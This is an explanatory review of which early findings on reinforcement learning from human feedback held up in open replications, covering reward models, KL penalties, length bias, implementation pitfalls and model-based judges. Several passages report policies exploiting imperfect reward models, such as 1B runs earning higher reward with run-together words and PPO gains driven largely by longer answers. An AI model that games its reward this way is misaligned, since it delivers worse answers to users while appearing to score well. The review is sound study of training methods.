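# Which early findings about reinforcement learning from human feedback held up when others repeated them

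## How RLHF works and what the early papers claimed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers developed the modern form of the method in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI applied it to language models in 2019 and used it to build ChatGPT in 2022. RLHF is now one of several training stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

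Much of what people in the field take for granted about RLHF comes from a handful of papers that OpenAI and Anthropic published between 2019 and 2022. The papers reported, for instance, that reward rises along a predictable curve during training, and that large models gain general ability from the process instead of losing it. Most of the models were closed, so outsiders had to try to reproduce the findings on open models, with whatever data the companies had released. Lambert cautions that published results in this field are "often noisy and hard to reproduce across multiple settings", and advises reading several papers on any topic before believing one.

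### Comparisons and the reward model

A pretrained language model has learned only to continue text. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Most teams therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on example answers. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write such answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

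Next, people compare the model's outputs, in a format that differs from paper to paper. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), labelers picked the best of four texts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), labelers chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and each pair in a ranking counts as a comparison, so one ranking supplied 6 to 36 comparisons.

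The reward model learns from these choices. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with the last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired contests, turns two scores into a predicted preference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the answer people actually chose, which penalizes a confident wrong prediction far more than a less confident one.

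The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged, and a reward of 2.3 has no meaning until someone chooses a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their contractors' demonstrations. Raw reward values from different papers are therefore not comparable.

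The formula treats disagreement as noise around a common ranking, and people often disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When choosing one text out of four, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with their hired labelers on only 38% of sentiment questions and 46% of summaries. Random guessing would give 25%. The labelers liked sentences copied whole from the source, and the summarization models learned to copy. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), that the labelers' preferences "did not always match our own". For its 2020 summarization work, described in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour and talked with them throughout. Labelers and researchers agreed on 77% of pairs of summaries.

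### Optimizing the policy

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets one score for the whole answer. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in all the early papers that used reinforcement learning, then adjusts the policy in small steps to make answers that scored better than expected more likely. The summarization policies of 2020 went through a million such rounds.

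A policy that pursues the score without restraint can end up with text that scores well and reads badly. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y | x) is the answer's probability under the policy in training, π₀(y | x) is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has doubled an answer's probability, the penalty for that answer is β times log 2, or 0.69β. The log ratio averaged over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence between the two models, which measures how far the policy has moved. It is expressed in nats because the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and 0.69 nats if the policy has stopped giving answers that held half of the starting model's probability and doubled the probability of the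 rest.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labelers judged only style.

Teams set the strength of the KL penalty very differently. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a coefficient of 0.001. Their runs typically stayed below a KL of 100 nats, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. A difference of 0.1 moves a predicted preference from 50% to about 52.5%, and they suspected that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for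 Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the coefficient to zero in all runs except those that studied the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues kept the penalty and, in their main models, also mixed in ordinary pretraining updates to protect performance on other tasks. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same penalty coefficient but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, and in some experiments they adjusted the coefficient during training to reach a target KL.

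There is a simpler way to use a reward model, with no further training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling the model writes n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the starting model follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, let u be the fraction of possible answers to a prompt that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the answers kept, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so if no two answers tie, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n for any prompt and reward model.

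Keeping the best of 16 answers gives a distance of 1.8 nats from the original model, and keeping the best of 1,000 gives about 6. Gao and colleagues needed 60,000 answers per prompt to reach 10. Larger distances take much more computation with this method, but the experimenter knows the exact distance, whereas in a reinforcement learning run they have to estimate it from samples.

### The six papers

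Most of the findings that others later checked came from six papers, four from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) studied prompting and reward models but did no reinforcement learning. They also developed the language models that Anthropic used for RLHF a few months later. Gao and colleagues used no new human labels, because measuring their curves with people would have cost too much. They replaced human labelers with a 6B reward model from the InstructGPT project, the "gold" model, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices. In model sizes, M stands for million and B for billion parameters.

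| Paper | Model sizes | Data | Headline claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 774M (GPT-2) | 5,000 best-of-four choices for style tasks, 60,000 for summarization | A few thousand judgments can change a model's style; summarizers learn to copy |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 1.3B and 6.7B | 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries | People prefer RLHF summaries to human-written ones and to those of much larger supervised models |
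| Askell and colleagues, 2021 | Seven sizes, 13M to 52B | A 14-conversation prompt; public ranking and right-or-wrong datasets | Learning from ranked preferences beats imitation, and often scales better |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 1.3B, 6B and 175B (GPT-3) | 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for rankings, 31,000 for PPO | Labelers prefer the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Seven sizes, 13M to 52B | About 160,000 comparisons from dialogues | RLHF improves large models on almost all standard language tests; reward rises roughly with the square root of KL |
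| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | Policies of 1.2B and 6B; proxy reward models of 3M to 3B | 100,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model | True quality first rises and then falls as the proxy score climbs, along a predictable curve |

### Anthropic's models and crowdworkers

The 2022 Anthropic paper made more separate empirical claims than any of the other early papers, and several depend on how Anthropic built its models and gathered its data. Anthropic trained both policies and reward models (which it calls preference models) at seven sizes: 13M, 42M, 197M, 810M, 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters. OpenAI had used only 6B reward models for InstructGPT, because training at 175B could be unstable.

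Bai and colleagues skipped the stage in which people write example answers. They started instead from context-distilled models. Askell and colleagues had written a prompt of 14 fictional conversations, some 4,600 words, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. A plain language model with this text in front of it carries on in the same manner. Context distillation builds that effect into the model, so that the prompt is no longer needed. It fine-tunes the model on the loss

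L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ the one in training. The new model, without the prompt, learns to make the predictions that the old one made with it.

Distilling a prompt into a model has a different effect from fine-tuning the model on the prompt's text. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, and distillation preserves that prediction. A model fine-tuned on the list does not predict 64 at the start of a new text, although it soon picks up the pattern once the counting starts. Distillation is not quite perfect, since crowdworkers preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time.

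How much change a given KL value represents may also depend on the starting model. Anthropic measured KL from a context-distilled model and OpenAI measured it from a model fine-tuned on demonstrations, so 10 nats may not represent the same amount of change in both cases.

The comparisons came from crowdworkers in the United States, mostly on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Early on, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. Workers talked with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, known as red-teaming, they tried to provoke the model and chose the *more harmful* reply, so those conversations contain a lot of information about what a model should avoid but little about how it should respond to a dangerous request.

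The data came in three batches. The base batch came from context-distilled models and has 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The second came from rejection sampling (best-of-n, usually with n = 16) and has 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. The third, the "online" batch, came from RLHF models that Anthropic replaced roughly every week for about five weeks, and has 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no harmlessness comparisons. Most of the paper's results are based on the "static" dataset, which combines the first two batches.

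Some features of this data could produce misleading results. Nearly all the replies came from 52B models. A 13M policy writes text very different from the reward model's training data, and this mismatch affects any trend across policy sizes. Anthropic chose its workers by the quality of their writing and did not screen them for agreement; they agreed with the company's own researchers only about 63% of the time. Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred replies containing links that did not work. The pool of workers also changed during the project, which Bai and colleagues say makes it harder to judge whether the weekly updates helped.

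The paper reports human preferences between whole models as Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. People choose a model with a 100-point lead 64% of the time. A one-point difference in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points, which gives the same 73% preference rate as the Bradley–Terry formula.

### What the companies released

The labs released only part of this work. Ziegler and colleagues published training code that ran only with a 124M model, along with fine-tuned versions of that model and some of the labels. OpenAI has since archived the repository, *lm-human-preferences*, with a note that the code "may no longer work". OpenAI released much more from the summarization project. It published all 64,832 comparisons and, according to its *Model Card* (2020), the weights of the 1.3B human-feedback model with code for evaluating it. It did not release the 6.7B policy, which produced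 the best results. Anthropic published its helpfulness comparisons with the 2022 paper and added the harmlessness comparisons later. Both sets are now standard in open research.

GPT-3, Anthropic's base models, and nearly all the trained policies and reward models remained closed. OpenAI released sample outputs from InstructGPT, but not the customer prompts or the contractors' demonstrations and rankings, so the most famous of the six papers is one of the hardest to repeat. Gao and colleagues built on the same closed models, and their gold reward model came from the InstructGPT work. The compute required was another barrier. Fine-tuning the 6.7B summarization model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days in 2020.

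### Ways of checking a finding, and the verdicts

A reproduction reruns a study with the original data or code, while a replication tests the same claim with different models or data. In practice the two often overlap. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained on OpenAI's released Reddit data, but they started from Pythia, a family of open models, and had GPT-3.5 judge the summaries instead of people. They call it a reproduction, which is fair for the data and the recipe, but it is closer to a replication in its models and judging.

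Many open groups also replace PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model or sampling during training, and needs much less computing power. Experiments with DPO can provide evidence for or against general claims about training on preferences, but they provide little evidence about how reward and KL change during PPO.

Testing an explanation means checking whether a result arises for the reason its authors gave. OpenAI's labelers preferred summaries from the 6.7B RLHF model to human-written ones 70% of the time. The model's summaries were also longer, and when OpenAI controlled for length, the figure fell to 65%. The labelers still preferred the model's summaries, but part of the original preference came from length rather than quality. A result can hold up even when its explanation is only partly right, so the two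 need separate verdicts.

A finding *held* if other groups, using their own models or data, got a result in the same direction over a comparable range. It *held in a narrower form* if the result recurs only under some conditions, such as above a certain model size, on certain tasks or early in training. It *came from the setup* if it disappears or reverses when others change a particular choice in the original experiment, such as who judged the answers or which models wrote them. It is *untested* if nobody has run an experiment that could confirm or refute it. Claims that require a 52B model or weeks of live crowdwork to test are the most likely to be untested.

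A failed replication is weaker evidence than a successful one. Huang and colleagues list more than 20 implementation details that matter in RLHF, and a team that gets one of them wrong may miss a real effect. To show that a finding came from a particular choice in the original setup, a team has to reproduce the effect first, then change that choice and see the effect disappear.

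## Whether the basic gains from RLHF could be reproduced

The most basic finding about RLHF is that people prefer the answers of a model trained with it to those of the same model after supervised fine-tuning alone. OpenAI also reported that answers get better still as the model grows, and that a small model trained with RLHF can be preferred to a far larger one trained without it. Open replications support the first two findings, although some of the improvement comes from answers getting longer. The main open replications did not test the third finding, which is the most famous.

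### What OpenAI measured

The first two results rest mainly on the 2020 summarization work. Stiennon and colleagues counted how often labelers preferred a model's summary to the one written by the Reddit post's author. The 1.3B RLHF model won 61% of these comparisons, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. The 6.7B RLHF model won about 70%. Labelers also scored summaries from 1 to 7, and gave the 6.7B RLHF model's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human summaries. The RLHF models improved most on coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information the summary contains.

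The supervised models were at a disadvantage, however. They learned only from summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, whereas the RLHF models also learned from tens of thousands of paid judgments. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect a comparable number of high-quality demonstrations, so their result leaves open whether spending the same money on better demonstrations would have worked as well.

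InstructGPT extended the claim from summaries to a wide range of instructions. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions being followed.

### Rebuilding the 2019 code

In October 2023 Huang and two colleagues, supported by the AI company Hugging Face, published a blog post called *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which describes how they rebuilt the code behind Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 paper. Huang's team presented the post the following year in the blog track of ICLR, a machine learning conference.

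They tried to match the original learning curves on the two style tasks, which were to continue a text with positive sentiment or with vivid description. They first had to get OpenAI's own code running. It worked on only one type of machine that they could rent, and part of OpenAI's data had been corrupted or lost, so they substituted similar text. The rebuilt code then produced nearly identical curves. Because the match is between reward curves, it confirms the training procedure but adds no evidence about whether people like the results.

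The main obstacle was a difference between two software libraries. Both versions of the code used Adam, a standard method for updating a network's weights. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size, √v, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by almost nothing. The two libraries apply ε differently:

TensorFlow (OpenAI's code): √v + ε

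PyTorch (most open code): √v + ε·√(1 − β₂ᵗ)

Here t is the number of updates so far, and β₂ is usually 0.999. At the first update the extra factor is about 0.03, so the same ε setting gives PyTorch a constant about thirty times smaller, which makes its early steps larger. On data recorded from OpenAI's code, PyTorch's Adam moved the policy about six times as far as the original in the first two epochs, measured by approximate KL divergence. A custom Adam using TensorFlow's formula came within 1% of the original. The discrepancy made little difference to the smallest GPT-2 model, but with GPT-2 XL, the largest, KL spiked to 17.5 in one run, although the target was 6.

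Huang and colleagues left the 2019 summarization tasks out of their reproduction. A run took almost four days and cost nearly $3,000 in rented computing, and training was brittle. In the run they describe, the reward rose but the policy overfitted, and they had trouble reproducing the copying that Ziegler and colleagues had reported. The style results held up, judging only by the training curves, and one difficult run is too little evidence to overturn the summarization result.

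### Reddit summaries on open models

In 2024, Huang and colleagues tried to reproduce OpenAI's later and better-documented summarization work. They trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters, four times each with different random seeds, for the same million rounds of reinforcement learning that OpenAI had used. They used a single learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and PPO at every size. OpenAI had tried at least seven learning rates each for its supervised models and its reward models, and had kept the best of several seeds for the reward models. Fixing the learning rate gave Huang and colleagues less opportunity to get a good result by picking the best of many runs.

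GPT-3.5 compared each model's summaries with the human ones for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and each pair was presented in random order. The win rate rose with model size, and the best 6.9B model won nearly 80% of comparisons. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also did better than the 1.3B model that OpenAI had released.

These results are good evidence that RLHF improves summaries and that larger models produce better ones. They do not show that the gains from scale come from the size of the policy, because in both OpenAI's experiments and the Pythia runs, each policy trained against a reward model of the same size. A larger policy therefore also learned from a more accurate reward.

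Two of the 1B runs failed badly. Their KL divergence from the starting model reached about 50 and 85 nats, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had begun to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The training objective did not reveal these failures, because the two runs earned *higher* total reward than the others, even after the KL penalty. The 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs. A group that did only one run at this size might have concluded either that RLHF works or that it ruins a model, depending on the seed.

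### Details that can break a run

Several of the implementation details that Huang and colleagues list concern how a model learns to stop, which papers rarely discuss. Language models end a text by producing a special end-of-text marker. Training software also needs a padding marker to bring all the texts in a batch to the same length, and many programmers use the end-of-text marker for both. The software leaves padding out of the training loss, so if the two markers are the same, it also leaves out the real ending of every example, and the model never learns to finish. Such a model often keeps adding to a summary that should have ended, which worsens RLHF's tendency to lengthen answers. Using a separate padding marker solves the problem.

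The reward model adds a second complication, because it can produce a score at every word but was trained only on the score at the end-of-text marker. The other scores are meaningless and almost always negative. In one example from a 1B reward model, the scores on the opening words ranged from about −4.5 to −7, while the score at the marker was 0.65. An answer that never ends therefore has no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave every such answer a fixed score of −1, as Ziegler and colleagues had done for texts without a full stop in the right place, and they suspect that Stiennon and colleagues did the same. On a scale where human summaries average zero, a summary that scores −1 would lose to an average human one 73% of the time. The fixed score therefore encourages the policy to finish within the limit, which was 53 tokens (word fragments) for Pythia.

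A third detail is dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. PPO divides the probability that the current policy gives each token by the probability the policy gave it when it wrote the answer. This ratio should be exactly 1 before the first update, and PPO stops rewarding changes that push it more than 20% away from 1. With dropout on, two passes over the same text give different probabilities, so the ratio differs from 1 before the policy has learned anything, and the same noise enters the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues therefore switched dropout off in all three stages, as Ziegler and colleagues had done for policy training.

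These three recommendations are based on explanations of how the code works, not on paired runs with and without each detail. Huang and colleagues ran such a comparison for another detail, reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch by their spread. Whitening made the summaries shorter and lowered the win rate, but at equal lengths the two versions performed about the same.

### Dialogue and instructions

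Summaries are short and fairly easy to judge, so they are a favorable case for RLHF. Two open projects tested RLHF on broader tasks and had people judge the results.

In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) presented an open software library for RLHF and tested it on OpenAI's summarization data and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. For the dialogues, they fine-tuned models from 160M to 20B parameters on the replies that Anthropic's workers had preferred, then trained each one further with PPO. At every size, human annotators preferred the PPO model to its fine-tuned counterpart at least 60% of the time. On summaries, PPO won more than 70% of comparisons at the two largest sizes.

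Havrilla and colleagues used the same 6B reward model for every policy, so policy size was not confounded with reward-model size. However, they compared each policy with a different baseline, so the results show that RLHF helps at every size, but not how much better a large RLHF model is than a small one. They had to stop training early to avoid overfitting to the reward model. They also found that without supervised fine-tuning first, PPO could raise the reward only at 6.9B and 20B.

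Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, studied single instructions such as "Discuss the causes of the Great Depression". They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 10,000 example answers, then collected human comparisons on another 10,000 instructions and used them to train the model further with PPO. Crowdworkers compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model also trained with PPO. The base model won 6.5% of these comparisons, the fine-tuned model 44.3% and the PPO model 55.1%.

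PPO thus added about 11 points, after supervised fine-tuning had already added 38. The experiment is also relevant to the comparison that Stiennon and colleagues could not afford. Fine-tuning on 52,000 example answers gave a win rate of 40.7%, no better than fine-tuning on 10,000. More examples of the same kind did not replace human comparisons, though better examples might have.

| Study | Models | Judge | Comparison | Result for PPO |
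|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | Pythia, 1B to 6.9B | GPT-3.5 | Human-written summaries | Nearly 80% for the best 6.9B model; under 20% for two 1B runs |
| Havrilla and colleagues, summaries | 440M to 20B | People | Fine-tuned model of the same size | Over 70% at the two largest sizes |
| Havrilla and colleagues, dialogue | 160M to 20B | People | Fine-tuned model of the same size | At least 60% at every size |
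| Dubois and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | People | text-davinci-003 | 55%, against 44% after fine-tuning alone |

This is a strong replication record for the field, since different teams using different model families and tasks all got results in the same direction as OpenAI's.

### How much of the gain is length

Nearly every team that has trained a model with PPO has found that its answers get longer. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, the average answer grew from 278 characters after fine-tuning to 637 after PPO. (The second figure appears in the paper as tokens, but the models could write at most 300 of those.)

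To limit the effect of length, Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human summaries ran from 24 to 48 tokens. They estimated that length accounted for about a third of the gap between the RLHF and supervised models at 6.7B. Their reward model also favored longer summaries. When a person made a small edit that improved a summary but also shortened it, the 6.7B reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

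Singhal, Xu and colleagues made the most serious case that response length explains RLHF's success in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They trained LLaMA 7B with PPO on three open datasets: WebGPT, a question-answering dataset in which people compared long answers; Stack, which ranks technical answers by their Stack Exchange votes; and RLCD, in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse reply in a dialogue.

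"A Long Way to Go" measured how much of the rise in reward remained when length was held constant. It sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bin. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so 98% of the gain came from a shift toward longer answers. This figure is imprecise because few answers after PPO were as short as those before it. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share of the gain not due to length rose to 15%.

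Then they discarded the learned reward model altogether and rewarded the policy for length alone:

R(y) = 1 − | length(y)/L − 1 |

The reward depends only on an answer's length. It is highest at the target length L and falls off evenly on either side. With a target of 156 tokens, an answer half that long earns 0.5.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after ordinary PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
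| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the fine-tuned model: ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight fine-tuned answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The policy trained only on length did about as well as the one trained on preferences, but the judges, a group of simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, were not just counting words. On RLCD, picking the longest of eight ordinary answers gave an average of 117 tokens and won 52% of comparisons (last row of the table), while the policy trained for length averaged 98 tokens and won 64%, so the training had changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible, because a policy that must write more while staying close to its starting point may add description instead of repeating itself. When they removed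 the penalty, the win rate on RLCD fell to 51%.

Their experiments are better evidence about weak reward models than about RLHF in general. The WebGPT reward model predicted only 61.5% of held-out human choices, while always picking the longer answer predicts 55.7%. When they rebalanced the Stack data so that longer answers weren't preferred more often, the new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before any reinforcement learning. Simulated annotators still preferred these answers to ordinary PPO's 57% of the time, so RLHF could improve answers on that dataset while shortening them. After the same rebalancing, the WebGPT reward model's accuracy was close to chance.

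The summarization results held up after controlling for length. Huang and colleagues grouped summaries by their length relative to the human-written one and found that the 6.9B PPO model beat the fine-tuned model in every group. The PPO model's win rate also increased with length, which may mean either that GPT-3.5 is biased toward long summaries or that longer summaries are better when the length limit is this tight. Havrilla and colleagues found further evidence with a different algorithm, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which learns from existing comparisons without sampling new answers. Its summaries were shorter than the fine-tuned model's, but human annotators often preferred them because they covered the key points better.

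The evidence is less clear for open-ended instructions. Dubois and colleagues do not separate the effects of length and quality in PPO's 11-point gain, and one of their results shows how large the effect of length could be. When crowdworkers compared each model with the same opponent, the 7B PPO model won 55.1% of comparisons and ChatGPT won 52.9%. Dubois and colleagues attribute this surprising result to an instruction that limited ChatGPT to 1,000 characters. In a similar automated test without the limit, ChatGPT won 89% of comparisons and the PPO model won 44%.

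The claim that RLHF beats supervised fine-tuning therefore holds, but more narrowly than a raw win rate suggests. For summaries, length explains some of the gain and quality explains the rest. For longer answers, a win rate that doesn't control for length doesn't show how much the content has improved.

### When a model replaces the human judge

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so many replications use a language model as the judge. Dubois and colleagues tested this substitution by building 13 simulated annotators from OpenAI's models, with varied prompts, and comparing their choices with the majority vote of three people. The simulated annotators agreed with the majority 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth person.

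They also trained and evaluated several methods twice, once with simulated feedback and judges and once with human ones. The two rankings were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.98. PPO beat fine-tuning by 10 points in the simulation and by 11 with people. Both the simulated judges and the crowdworkers preferred longer responses, so the substitution did not introduce that preference.

Individual scores were less reliable. The simulated judges gave ChatGPT a win rate of 61%, while people gave it 53%. The simulated judges also placed ChatGPT well above the PPO model, though people had ranked the PPO model slightly higher. A more serious problem appears when the same judge both supplies the training data and grades the result. The PPO model trained on simulated preferences won 47% with the simulated judges, compared with 37% for the fine-tuned model. With human judges it won 43%,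 no better than the fine-tuned model's 44%, so the apparent gain was specific to the simulated judges.

The Pythia policies learned from a reward model trained on human choices, and GPT-3.5 only graded them, so they could not have succeeded by learning GPT-3.5's particular preferences. But their 80% is not comparable with the 70% that OpenAI got from human labelers, so it doesn't show that the open models did better than the original. Singhal and colleagues used simulated annotators for all their win rates, and people might have found a larger difference between the length-only policy and the ordinary one. These figures are for judges built on 2023 models and tested on fairly simple requests with a single reply, so they are weak evidence of how well a current model would judge a long conversation.

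### The 1.3B model and the 175B model

InstructGPT is best known for the finding that people preferred its 1.3B version to GPT-3, a model more than 100 times as large. None of the open projects described above repeated this comparison. Havrilla and colleagues always compared models of equal size, and Huang and colleagues tested models only up to 6.9B. Dubois and colleagues found that a 7B model could narrowly beat text-davinci-003, but OpenAI had already trained that model with human feedback, so this was not a comparison with an untuned model. The closest result comes from OpenAI's own summarization work, in which the 1.3B RLHF model beat a supervised model ten times its size.

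The original comparison was less direct than the famous sentence implies. For every model, Ouyang and colleagues measured how often labelers preferred its outputs to those of the 175B GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning. Labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to that model more often than they preferred the plain 175B GPT-3 to it.

The prompts also probably favored InstructGPT, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, because they came from customers who were using earlier InstructGPT models and were therefore writing instructions. To check whether this explained the result, they gave GPT-3 a prefix containing examples of instructions being followed. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prefix, and the team used the one the reward model scored highest. Labelers still preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model. The team also tested prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 itself,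 and the results did not change significantly. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. The preference is therefore unlikely to be due to one set of prompts or one group of labelers, although OpenAI hired both groups through the same vendors.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the 1.3B model had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and GPT-3 had been through neither. An untuned model is also a weak baseline for instruction following. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, the 175B GPT-3 produced three more story prompts. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, supervised fine-tuning alone accounted for more than three quarters of the improvement from the base model to the PPO model. If InstructGPT was similar, much of the 1.3B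 model's advantage came from learning to treat a prompt as a request during supervised fine-tuning, and the rest came from RLHF.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF made models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size did, "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution". About 57% of those customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering. For writing and brainstorming, people can easily prefer a small model that does what it is asked to a large one that does not. That preference does not show that the small model knows as much or reasons as well. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the larger InstructGPT models gave more truthful and informative answers than GPT-3, but the 1.3B model did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of its own size.

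## Whether reward models improve steadily with size and data

Larger policies in the summarization experiments may have done better partly because their reward models were larger too. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic measured reward models separately and reported that accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size and of the amount of training data. Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer people chose.

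Later work confirms that reward model accuracy tends to rise with model size and data, but doesn't establish that it rises in a straight line. The gains are large for many questions with a correct answer and small for matters of taste. More accurate reward models often don't produce better policies, contrary to what Anthropic expected.

### What Anthropic measured

Bai and colleagues trained reward models at all seven of their sizes on the static dataset. Each model saw the data only once, at a fixed learning rate, so its accuracy partway through training gives a rough idea of what a smaller dataset would have achieved. The trends were more regular for helpfulness alone than for the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness they fitted this formula:

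accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons, so a 100B model trained on 80,000 comparisons should reach 72%. The paper does not give the base of the logarithms. If they are natural, the gains are small. Making the model ten times larger would add 1.6 points, doubling the data would add 1.0, and going from 13M to 52B parameters, a factor of 4,000, would add about 6. Whatever the base, doubling the data helps about as much as making the model 4.4 times larger.

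The paper lists "some idiosyncrasies" next to the claim, and the main one concerns summarization. When Anthropic trained the same series of models on OpenAI's summary comparisons, the learning curves changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple formula fitted them. Bai and colleagues suggest this may be because a 6B model had written the summaries. If so, the trend depends on whether the reward model is larger than the model that wrote the text it judges. Anthropic's own data could not reveal this effect, because 52B models wrote nearly all of it and no reward model was larger.

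Accuracy also fell when both answers in a pair were good. Bai and colleagues give three reasons: good answers are harder to tell apart, the training data contains few of them, and two good answers usually have similar scores. They therefore expect diminishing returns from RLHF as policies improve.

Larger reward models could also learn helpfulness and harmlessness at once, although a model trained on only one did much worse than chance on the other. Giving the harmlessness data ten times its normal weight raised the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% at 13M parameters but by only 1.5% at 52B.

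### Learning from comparisons and from web votes

A few months earlier, Askell and colleagues had asked whether a model learns more about quality from comparisons than from good examples. They trained one set of models on pairs of better and worse texts, and another set to imitate only the better text in each pair. They then used the imitation models to rank new texts by average log-probability per token.

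Models trained on comparisons did much better than models trained by imitation on three tasks where quality is a matter of degree: ranking summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of an event, and judging which of two situations is more pleasant. Their lead also tended to grow with model size. Askell and colleagues find this advantage intuitive, because a model trained by imitation must either learn from only the best texts, which leaves little data, or learn to copy mediocre ones too. The two methods performed about equally well on six tasks with right-or-wrong labels, such as whether a program passes its tests.

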